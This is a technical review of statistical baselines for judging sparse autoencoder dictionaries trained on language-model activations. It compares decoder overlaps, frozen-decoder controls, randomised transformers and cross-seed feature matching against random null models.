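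Other researchers count redundant features instead of averaging over pairs. Choi and colleagues report the share of a dictionary that is neither dead nor duplicated, which averaged about 95% for six existing SAE designs across four vision and language models. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that such counts should also reflect how much each feature is used. In the SAEs they examined, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, those ten appear in only 0.12% of the pairs, so they barely affect an ordinary average. Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of activation were more redundant than the rest and harder to interpret.

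Coherence, the largest absolute overlap, is an older measure from signal processing. Donoho and Elad proved that if a dictionary has coherence $\mu$, any code with fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active features is the unique sparsest way to write its activation. The random dictionary in the running example has a $\mu$ of 0.121, so the guarantee covers at most four active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's language-model SAEs did best near an L0 of about 200, far above that limit, and one near-duplicate pair would lower the limit further. The theorem covers the worst case, so codes with more active features may still be unique. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a version that is less sensitive to individual pairs, mean self-coherence, which is the mean squared overlap to which the Welch bound applies.

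Less overlap does not always mean a better dictionary. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main artificial dataset, the true features are at right angles, so any overlap is an error, but a language model's features may overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares standard SAEs with one based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before choosing the next. Overlaps in the standard dictionaries were sharply concentrated at zero, while those in the matching-pursuit dictionary were more spread out, with many away from zero. A standard encoder computes all its feature activations at once, so overlapping directions cause false readings. The subtraction step lets matching pursuit tolerate more overlap. The lower overlap in standard dictionaries may therefore reflect the limits of their encoders rather than how the model arranges its features.

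### What produces the excess

Several processes can push overlaps above chance, and they affect different parts of the histogram.

A direction shared by all the features would move the whole histogram to the right. The mean overlap measures this almost directly. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the average of the $N$ directions, then

$$\text{mean overlap} = \frac{N\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 - 1}{N-1} \approx \lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

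In the 2023 measurement, the mean of 0.0026 implies that $\mathbf{m}$ had length 0.05, so the average feature had a component of only 0.05 along the shared direction. If every feature had this component, the histogram would shift by 0.0026 and its variance would hardly change. A uniform shared component therefore can't explain the fourfold variance. The shift may be small partly because an SAE has a separate bias vector, which can represent the average activation.

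However, a strong direction shared by the true features can cause many SAE features to die. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with artificial data in which each true direction mixes an independent part with a common part. When the expected overlap between true directions was zero, every method worked well. When it was 0.9, more than 95% of the features died in a standard SAE design, and about 41% died in the design that the paper proposes. An expected overlap of 0.9 is hundreds of times the mean in the 2023 data, so this experiment is weak evidence about dictionaries with as little overlap as the 2023 one.

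Features that occur together can widen the middle of the histogram. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with five artificial features at right angles to each other, where two are active on average and feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, slightly too low. The directions for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, because including part of a feature that is likely to be present improves reconstruction when the SAE can't activate both. With negative correlations, the four directions gained a negative component instead.

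This mixing also creates overlap between the directions of features that are not correlated with each other. Suppose each of the four directions gains a component of 0.3 along feature 0. Each then overlaps by 0.3 with the direction for feature 0, if that direction stays correct, and by $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ with each of the other three. If the component is −0.3, the overlap with feature 0 becomes −0.3, but the other overlaps are still 0.09. In a large dictionary, many weak correlations would add many small overlaps of both signs.

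For real SAEs, the evidence that co-occurrence increases with decoder overlap is strongest at high overlaps. Leask and colleagues compared features from two GPT-2 Small SAEs and found that, among pairs with a decoder overlap above 0.5, the overlap accounted for 87% of the variance in how similarly the features activated. This correlation could arise because the features represent related things or because they are nearly the same feature. At lower overlaps, the connection is less obvious. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* identifies families of features that often activate on the same scientific abstracts, but reports no meaningful clusters when the decoder matrix is reordered to group similar directions. The families usually have a broad parent feature and narrower children that seldom activate with each other, so features can be related without their directions being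 tightly clustered.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. It should add pairs with overlaps far above chance but below 1. Choi and colleagues give an example from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Their smaller dictionary had a feature for golden retrievers. Their larger one had six features for details such as fur, tails and muzzles, which overlapped with the golden retriever feature by 0.65 to 0.75 and with one another by about 0.5. In 768 dimensions, an overlap of 0.5 is 14 standard deviations above chance.

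We would expect a figure of about 0.5 if each narrow direction overlaps by 0.7 with the broad one and their remainders are at right angles to each other, because any two narrow directions would then overlap by $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. So the narrow features may share little except the broad direction. Choi and colleagues' method produced more splitting of this kind than two standard designs, which kept a nearly identical retriever feature in both dictionary sizes. The amount of splitting in a histogram therefore depends on both the training method and the dictionary size.

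Near-duplicates produce a separate spike in overlaps close to 1. Without a penalty on similar directions, Choi and colleagues' method left an average of 5,564 duplicates among 12,288 directions on CLIP and 3,191 on Pythia-160M. When they penalised high overlap between features active on the same input, the counts fell to 1 and 0. Nearly all of these duplicates were therefore unnecessary for representing the model's activations.

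Other training failures are harder to recognise from a histogram. An L0 that is too low widens the middle of the histogram, but so would real correlations between the model's features. An L0 that is too high also leads to mixed directions. Dead features can hide an excess of overlap, because a feature that never activates may stay close to its random starting direction and make the dictionary look more like chance. Changing L0 or adding a similarity penalty alters the overlaps without changing the underlying model, so at least some of the excess in trained dictionaries comes from the SAE. Finding out how much of Walker's pattern comes from the SAE would require training SAEs at several values of L0 on each layer and checking whether the middle layers still stand out.

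## Which kind of randomness is the right comparison?

Trained decoder directions overlap more than isotropic random ones, but an isotropic baseline is easy to exceed. It contains no information about the model, including which dimensions the model's activations use. Other null models keep part of the real structure and randomise the rest, so overlap greater than they produce has fewer possible explanations.

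| Null model | How to generate it | What a result beyond it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | Draw vectors of independent normal values and scale them to length one | The directions do not cover the space evenly |
| Covariance-matched directions | Draw normal vectors with the covariance of the activations or decoder directions, then scale them | Uneven use of dimensions does not explain the overlaps |
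| Mixtures or shuffles of decoder directions | Add real directions with random weights, or shuffle each coordinate's values between features | The directions have structure that the mixing or shuffling destroys |
| Frozen random decoder | Fix the decoder at random values and train the rest of the SAE | The SAE's score depends on learning the directions |
| Randomly initialised transformer | Train an ordinary SAE on a model with random weights | The result depends on what the model learned |

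Researchers mostly use frozen decoders and random transformers to find chance values for an SAE's scores, such as how well it reconstructs activations. A frozen decoder's overlaps are at chance by construction.

### Effective dimension

Suppose a model's activations have 2,048 dimensions but vary in only 500 of them. An SAE's decoder directions would probably lie mostly within those 500. Even if the directions were drawn independently at random from the 500 dimensions, about one pair in 80 would overlap by more than 0.1. The isotropic null for the full space predicts one pair in 350,000. Rejecting that null would show only that the directions are concentrated in some dimensions, and a cut-off based on it would produce many false positives among unrelated features.

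We can summarise this crowding as an effective dimension. Isotropic directions in $d$ dimensions have an expected squared overlap of $1/d$, so the dimension that would produce an observed value is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\text{mean squared overlap}}.$$

The formula also has a meaning when the directions are not isotropic. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be independent draws from any distribution of unit vectors, and let $M$ be the average of $\mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^{\top}$. The squared overlap is $\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{a}$. Averaging over $\mathbf{b}$ gives $\mathbf{a}^{\top}M\mathbf{a}$, and averaging over $\mathbf{a}$ gives

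$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b})^2\big] = \operatorname{tr}(M^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 .$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the share of the directions' total squared length along one principal axis, so the eigenvalues add up to 1. If $r$ axes have equal shares and the others have none, then $\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = r \times (1/r)^2 = 1/r$, and the effective dimension, which is the reciprocal of this sum, is $r$. If the shares are unequal, the effective dimension is smaller than the number of axes with nonzero shares.

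The overlaps between frequent features in Nanda's 2023 SAE had a mean close to zero and a variance of 0.002. The effective dimension for these features is therefore $1/0.002$, or about 500, in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

An effective dimension of 500 could arise in several ways. The directions could be isotropic in 500 dimensions, or a single axis could have 3.9% of the squared length, with the rest spread evenly over the other 2,047. The dictionary could also cover the whole space but contain many near-copies. Nearest neighbours would help distinguish these cases. With about 6,550 frequent features, the median nearest-neighbour overlap would be 0.16 if the directions were isotropic in 500 dimensions, about 0.11 if each direction had a component of ±0.2 along one common axis, and close to 1 if most features had near-copies. The effective dimension doesn't identify the crowded axes or explain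 why they are crowded.

The effective dimension can even exceed the real dimension. In the running example, a dictionary at the Welch bound would have an effective dimension of 2,681 in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

Measuring overlaps between a trained dictionary and an isotropic one cannot detect crowding, because the mean squared overlap between the two will be close to $1/d$ however crowded the trained dictionary is.

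### Matching the covariance

A covariance-matched null controls for uneven use of dimensions. To build one, estimate a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, draw vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scale each to length one. The important choice is whether to estimate $\Sigma$ from the activations or from the decoder directions.

A null that draws random directions with the activations' covariance can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a vision model in which one principal axis accounts for 96% of the variance. Directions drawn with that covariance would nearly all lie close to the axis, pointing one way or the other. If the remaining variance covered many dimensions, half of all pairs would have an absolute overlap above 0.85, and almost no overlap would count as surprising. Yet when the researchers matched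 features between separately trained SAEs on these activations, the median best overlap in one control condition was only 0.39. The decoder directions clearly did not follow the activation covariance, probably because an SAE can use a few features for the dominant axis and the rest for everything else.

Using the decoder directions' own covariance avoids that problem, but it also gives the null dictionary nearly the same mean squared overlap as the real one, so only other statistics can differ. Nearest-neighbour overlap is a good choice. In the earlier example of a random dictionary with every direction duplicated, the covariance-matched null would have a median nearest-neighbour overlap of about 0.09, compared with the real value of 1.

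Covariance matching became prominent through a different measurement, how much moving an activation along some direction changes a model's predictions. Wes Gurnee's *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (2024) compared SAE reconstructions with random perturbations of similar error. In the residual stream, substituting the reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random perturbation did. This suggested that SAEs make systematic errors in directions that matter to the model.

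Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a better baseline. They drew two random vectors from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, then perturbed activations along the difference between them. Against this baseline, the reconstruction errors no longer looked pathological, although the results varied by layer. SAE feature directions all affected the output more than isotropic directions did, but whether their effect exceeded the new baseline's depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

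An earlier study found that moving from the original activation towards a real one had more effect than moving towards a random one with matched covariance. Moving towards another activation partly removes the original, which has a large effect by itself. When Lee and Heimersheim used differences between two other activations instead, the gap between real and random almost disappeared. Matching the covariance is therefore not enough if the null and the real directions differ in some other way that affects the measurement.

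### Mixtures and shuffles

Adding up all the decoder directions in a dictionary with independent normal weights gives a random vector with exactly the dictionary's covariance (up to scale), so this is equivalent to the covariance-matched null. A mixture of only a few directions keeps more of the real structure, but it also resembles the directions used to make it. An equal mixture of ten orthogonal directions overlaps with each of them by $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, so the comparison must exclude those ten.

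A related problem arises in *SteerCheck* (2026) with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each steering vector is the average of the differences between paired activations. One null gives each difference a random sign before averaging, which keeps the data and the method but should remove any consistent effect. *SteerCheck* warns that the resulting vector can still be aligned with the original. Another null draws directions from the eight principal axes with the most variance. In eight dimensions, random overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.35, so an overlap of 0.3 would be ordinary.

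Randomly reversing whole directions in a dictionary leaves every absolute overlap unchanged, so it tests only whether positive overlaps outweigh negative ones. The mean overlap in Nanda's SAE is about 270 standard deviations from zero under this null, compared with more than 500 under the isotropic null. The shared component is still clear, but the isotropic null exaggerates the evidence for it because the SAE's overlaps are more spread out than those of isotropic random directions.

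Shuffling each coordinate's values between features, then rescaling, preserves any tendency for particular coordinates to be large. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so it makes sense to rotate the directions to their principal axes first. The shuffle then approximately preserves the covariance, as well as any unusual distribution of values along each axis, which a normal draw would lose.

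Shuffling whole decoder directions between features leaves the set of overlaps unchanged, so it is useless as a null for decoder geometry. It does break the link between each feature's encoder vector and its decoder direction, which makes it suitable for checking whether a benchmark score depends on that link. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control SAE shuffled this way.

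### Decoders with built-in zeros

Some SAEs restrict their decoder directions in ways that change the chance distribution of overlaps. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), each direction has only a few nonzero coordinates, at positions drawn at random before training. The smallest version for Pythia-70M uses seven of 512 coordinates per direction, which cuts the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 73.

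If each direction has seven nonzero coordinates at random positions among 512, 91% of pairs have no position in common, so their overlap is exactly zero. The remaining pairs usually share just one position, but their overlap can still be large because each direction has so few nonzero coordinates. The next table compares three nulls in 512 dimensions. The clustered null divides the coordinates into blocks of seven and confines each direction to one block. In both sparse nulls, the nonzero values are random with either sign.

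| Null in 512 dimensions | Pairs with zero overlap | Mean absolute overlap | Pairs beyond ±0.2 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0% | 0.035 | 0.0005% | 512 |
| Seven random positions | 91% | 0.009 | 1.4% | 512 |
| Seven positions in one block | 99% | 0.004 | 0.9% | 511 |

For purely geometric reasons, a sparse decoder has a much lower typical overlap than isotropic chance but more than 2,000 times as many pairs beyond ±0.2. Someone comparing it with the isotropic baseline could therefore wrongly conclude from the mean absolute overlap that training had spaced the features carefully, or from the count of large overlaps that many features were related. The effective dimension does not reveal the problem because it is practically the same in every row.

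For these SAEs, the appropriate null model keeps each direction's nonzero positions and redraws only the values, because the positions were random from the start and reflect nothing learned in training.

Matching only the number of nonzero coordinates is not enough, as one of Mendoza-Smith's controls shows. With 200 nonzero coordinates per direction, a clustered SAE had 6.2% dead features and a reconstruction error of 0.52, compared with 0.7% and 0.42 when the positions were random. Other measures of similarity also need a carefully matched null. To compare when features fire, Mendoza-Smith uses a null matched on firing rate, because two features that fire often will often coincide by chance.

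### Freezing part of the SAE

Comparing random directions with trained ones does not show whether an SAE needed to learn its directions to do well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* addresses that question with two experiments, one on artificial data and one on real activations.

The artificial data had 3,200 true features, drawn uniformly from the sphere in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs were trained on this data with the correct dictionary size and L0, and each true feature's highest overlap with any decoder direction was then measured. Under the isotropic null, a typical best match would be 0.34, and an overlap of 0.8 would essentially never occur.

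When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with an overlap above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

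Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true directions. The authors acknowledge that the features in this test occur independently, unlike those in a language model. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again performed best.

For real activations, the authors constrained part of each SAE to random values:

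- A frozen decoder keeps its initial random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder fixes the random vectors that determine what each feature responds to, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, a language model describes a feature and then predicts from the description which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single most useful feature predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment. Causal editing changes features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

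These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

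The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability and the trained one scored 0.90, where guessing would give 0.50. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Those two baseline figures come from different SAEs, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen variant. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. With only three training runs per variant, the non-significant comparisons aren't good evidence of equal performance.

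Some of the close results reflect a weak test. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An SAE can therefore score about 0.49 on that layer without doing anything useful, so the other baselines' scores of 0.48 to 0.52 are hard to interpret as success.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, pointing anywhere. Training could therefore move the nearest starting direction to an overlap of about 0.67 with any given feature, compared with about 0.09 for the best chance overlap in a dictionary of this size. Partly learned directions may thus explain the soft-frozen SAE's success, even if, as the paper argues, a randomly placed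 cap of this width is astronomically unlikely to contain any particular true feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible overlap to about 0.40, but causal editing falls only from 0.73 to 0.68, so precise alignment does not seem to matter much for that test. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner null, and it was clearly worse at editing on Gemma's layer 12.

The authors chose 0.8 because an ordinary SAE had already reached 0.80 variance explained after 5% of training, out of a final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They suggest that SAEs may mostly make small adjustments to random directions. Liu's experiments also show reconstruction levelling off early, but they complicate the idea that the directions change little. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when separately trained dictionaries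 were no more similar to each other than random ones. Their similarity then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, so an SAE can evidently keep learning directions long after its reconstruction error has levelled off.

Another objection is that groups of features might be meaningful even if individual ones are not. The authors reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, so a dictionary whose features are only meaningful in groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They also tested probes that use five features instead of one, and trained SAEs beat the best frozen baseline by only 3 to 8 percentage points. This test is limited because a meaningful group could have more than five features.

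Reconstruction remains the clearest advantage of trained directions. On Gemma, the covariance-matched frozen decoder left about three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in a model of satellite images, where an SAE with a frozen random decoder left eight times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAEs. Its features were still as selective for concepts such as water or cropland as trained features were, so the selectivity came from sparsity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. A frozen decoder that scores well on a test shows that the test doesn't require learned directions, but the trained directions could still be correct.

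A frozen baseline needs as much care as the SAE under test. Covariance matching improved reconstruction for frozen decoders but reduced it from 0.48 to 0.11 for frozen encoders, so the paper recommends it only for decoders. A random SAE should also have about as many active features as the SAE under test, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* adjusts the threshold of one of its random controls. One frozen SAE is a single draw from the null, so it is better to train several, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does with five random decoders.

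### Randomising the transformer

Even if an SAE learns its directions, they may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the language model learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). One version replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. They also fed a trained model a fresh random vector for each token, so the same word had no consistent representation.

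In many settings, the SAEs on random models had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those on trained models. The SAEs on models with inconsistent token vectors did much worse, with interpretability scores near chance. So the scores detect something, but it can be present even when the transformer is untrained.

Part of the explanation may be that a random network passes on structure from its input. If a token's vector is a sum of feature directions, $\sum_i x_i\mathbf{d}_i$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $\sum_i x_i(W\mathbf{d}_i)$. The directions change, but the same few features remain active, and an SAE can still look for them. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may add sparse structure of their own, but they don't settle which effect matters more.

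The features did differ in how widely their strongest activations spread across different tokens. Heap and colleagues found that this spread increased in later layers of trained models, as expected if features became more abstract. In random models it stayed low, which means that most features responded to one or a few particular tokens. Such features are easy to describe, so they can score well. A commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* relays a similar view from other researchers, that the results are valid but partly due to the automatic scoring method.

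The null is also easier to beat in some settings. The gap was larger for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess-playing models found clear differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way most words are.

Their main comparisons use scores, not decoder overlaps. To measure how much of the excess overlap in a trained dictionary comes from the text and the architecture, one would train SAEs with identical settings on the trained and random versions of a model and compare their histograms of decoder overlaps. The random version would keep the statistics of the text, including which words occur together, so it would be a much more demanding null than isotropic directions.

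Comparing SAEs from different training runs may distinguish trained models from random ones better than interpretability scores do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and again found that they could get high interpretability scores. But their features did not reappear in SAEs trained from different random seeds, while some of the features from the trained GPT-2 did.

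## When does a match between two dictionaries beat chance?

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. Researchers tend to trust a feature more if it appears in both. But a good match could be a coincidence, and the similarity expected by chance depends on the matching rule, the dimension and the number of candidates.

### Matching rules and their chance levels

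For a direction $\mathbf{a}_i$ in dictionary A, the maximum cosine similarity with dictionary B is

$$\text{MCS}_i = \max_j \; \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_j ,$$

and the MMCS is the mean of this over all the directions in A. Several directions in A can have the same partner in B. One-to-one matching forbids this. It pairs each direction with a different partner, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the largest total overlap $\sum_i \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)}$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing exactly, but its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size.

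Suppose A and B each have two directions in a plane, A's at 35 and 85 degrees and B's at 0 and 55 degrees. Both of A's directions are closest to B's direction at 55 degrees, with overlaps of 0.94 and 0.87, so the MMCS is 0.90. The best one-to-one pairing matches 35 with 0 and 85 with 55, which lowers the mean to 0.84.

The two rules therefore have different chance levels. For two random dictionaries of 2,048 directions in 128 dimensions, the order-statistic rule for nearest neighbours gives an expected MMCS of 0.30. One-to-one matching lowers the mean by about 3%, because some directions can't be paired with their best match. Ignoring the sign of the overlaps raises the mean by about 5%, the same effect as doubling the number of candidates.

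Dictionary size matters in the same way. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, an early study of a 128-dimensional layer, reports that MMCS rose quickly with dictionary size and then levelled off. Some increase would occur even if the SAEs had learned nothing, because in 128 dimensions the MMCS from searching random directions rises from 0.25 with 256 directions to 0.33 with 8,192.

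When the dimension is small, a fairly high score can be no better than chance. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose the mean absolute overlap under one-to-one matching as a standard measure of agreement between training runs. They tested it on artificial data with 16 true features in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true features, while a standard SAE peaked at 0.72 and ended at 0.63. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of that size would score between 0.6 and 0.65, so the standard SAE may have finished no better than chance. On language-model activations, they report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which is well above chance because random dictionaries there would score below 0.2.

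### The lower peak in Huben's experiment

Robert Huben made the comparison with random dictionaries in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*. He used the small transformer from the replication study, which has six layers and MLPs of 128 neurons. Six SAEs were trained on the activations of one MLP layer, with the same sparsity penalty but different random initializations. They had 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features.

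When Huben compared the 1,024-feature dictionary with the 8,192-feature one, the MCS values formed two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. The upper peak consists of features that the larger dictionary reproduces almost exactly. The lower peak might have come from partly matching features, so Huben checked whether unrelated directions would also produce it. He generated isotropic random dictionaries of the same shapes, calculated the MCS between them, and compared the resulting histogram with the original below 0.5.

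The order-statistic rule predicts the location of the lower peak. For one direction and 8,192 random candidates in 128 dimensions, the most likely best match is about 0.32, and 90% of best matches fall between 0.29 and 0.37. Only about one unrelated direction in 150,000 would have a best match above 0.5, so Huben's cut-off discards almost no matches that arise by chance.

Huben compared the histograms using the earth-mover distance, the least total movement of probability (amount times distance) that turns one histogram into the other. He generated four random comparisons to see how much they differed from each other. On the whole they were closer to each other than to the real data, but the distances were within a factor of two, and in one case a random histogram was closer to the real one than to another random one. A random comparison with 16,384 candidates instead of 8,192 was much further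 from all of them. Doubling the candidates moves the median only from 0.325 to 0.339, so the method can detect small shifts.

The fit also gives some evidence that the unrelated directions occupy more than 64 of the layer's 128 dimensions, since the peak would have been at about 0.44 if they had occupied only 64. So the isotropic null seems adequate here, although it often isn't for larger models. The agreement held for dictionaries of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 features and was weaker for 512. The smallest dictionary had only seven features below 0.5, too few to compare.

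Huben then compared each small dictionary with two larger ones. A feature's best match was usually about as close in one larger dictionary as in the other, whether the similarity was high or near 0.3. More than 90% of the features in the smallest dictionary had close matches, compared with less than 25% in the 4,096-feature dictionary. The number of closely matched features still grew with dictionary size, but the number of unmatched ones grew faster.

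### What a chance-level match leaves open

Huben lists three possible reasons for a feature to match no better than chance. It may be dead, it may be fitting noise, or it may be meaningful but missing from the other dictionary. He could not distinguish between these with his data.

Later work supports the last explanation for at least some features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They also gave each feature an automatic description and an interpretability score. One feature had the description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE overlapped with it by only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose picked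 this pair because the two scores differed so much, so it is not typical. Features shared by more seeds had higher scores on average, but many features found in only one SAE also scored well.

Extra features can also lower agreement between dictionaries. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with only 80 true features. The learned dictionaries had a mean overlap of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other. When an SAE has twice as many features as the data, several learned directions can fit the same true feature, and runs with different seeds learn different ones.

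Two SAEs can even reconstruct the same component perfectly with directions that barely overlap. Delisle and Tan prove this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* for activations that lie along a single axis $\mathbf{v}$. For activations pointing in one direction along the axis, one SAE can use the pair

$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. If both features fire equally, the $\mathbf{u}$ parts cancel and the sum lies along $\mathbf{v}$. Another SAE can do the same with a different perpendicular direction $\mathbf{u}'$. Every overlap between the two pairs is then $\cos^2\theta$. At $\theta = 70$ degrees this is 0.12, about the chance level for a GPT-2 dictionary of the size they trained.

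Something similar seems to happen in real models. In the middle layers of several models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance on one axis. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they removed each one. In five models with a dominant axis, only 5–11% of the 50 highest-ranked features had a match of 0.7 or more in another seed, compared with 47–63% of all features.

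For one pair of GPT-2 SAEs, the mean best match among the top 50 was 0.178, and three of the 50 were above 0.7. The other 47 must therefore have averaged about 0.13, the value expected by isotropic chance for 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions. It would be a mistake to discard these features as noise, because they had some of the largest measured effects in the dictionary, or to treat each as a separate concept, because together they rebuild one shared component. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant axis before training and added it back afterwards, the share of GPT-2's top 50 with a match rose from 5.5% to 73%.

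### Agreement during training

A chance level also helps track two SAEs as they learn. Liu reports MMCS as a multiple of his order-statistic baseline. In the 128-dimensional modular-arithmetic transformer, TopK dictionaries eventually reached an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times random. Dividing 0.73 by 2.44 gives a chance level of 0.30, the expected value for a dictionary of 2,048 directions.

The average doesn't show how many features agree. An MMCS of 0.73 could mean that every feature has a fairly good match, or that 61% match perfectly and the rest are at chance. The histogram of MCS values would distinguish these two cases.

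On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, Liu varied the dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, a measure of how many dimensions they mainly use. With enough training, agreement at every size converged to between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random baseline. Agreement had appeared to depend on whether the ratio of dictionary size to effective rank passed a threshold, probably because some SAEs had not trained for long enough.

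It would be easy to conclude that the Pythia dictionaries agree better than the arithmetic ones, since 4.5 is more than 2.44. But the ratio has a different ceiling in each setting. With a chance level of 0.30, two identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, where dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 directions have a chance level of 0.10 to 0.12 and a ceiling of 8 to 10. Their MMCS would then be roughly 0.4 to 0.6, lower than the 0.73 for the arithmetic model. A better measure for comparing settings is

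$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical dictionaries. It gives about 0.61 for the arithmetic model and between about 0.35 and 0.5 for Pythia.

Liu also found that a training procedure can temporarily raise a score far above chance. In one experiment, resampling, which restarts dead features from new directions, raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, about three times the random baseline. The score then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics. Both runs may have restarted many features towards the same poorly reconstructed activations. Measuring agreement again later in training can reveal such a spike, but comparison with an isotropic null cannot, because the directions really are similar.

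*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same approach to a wider set of measures, each with its own random baseline. With limited training, reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. The choice of baseline matters at that precision, because the chance levels for MMCS and one-to-one matching differ by about 3%. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in when features fire and what they do lagged behind. The paper therefore recommends reporting reconstruction, calibrated decoder matching, agreement on new activations, and a test against known features or a practical task.

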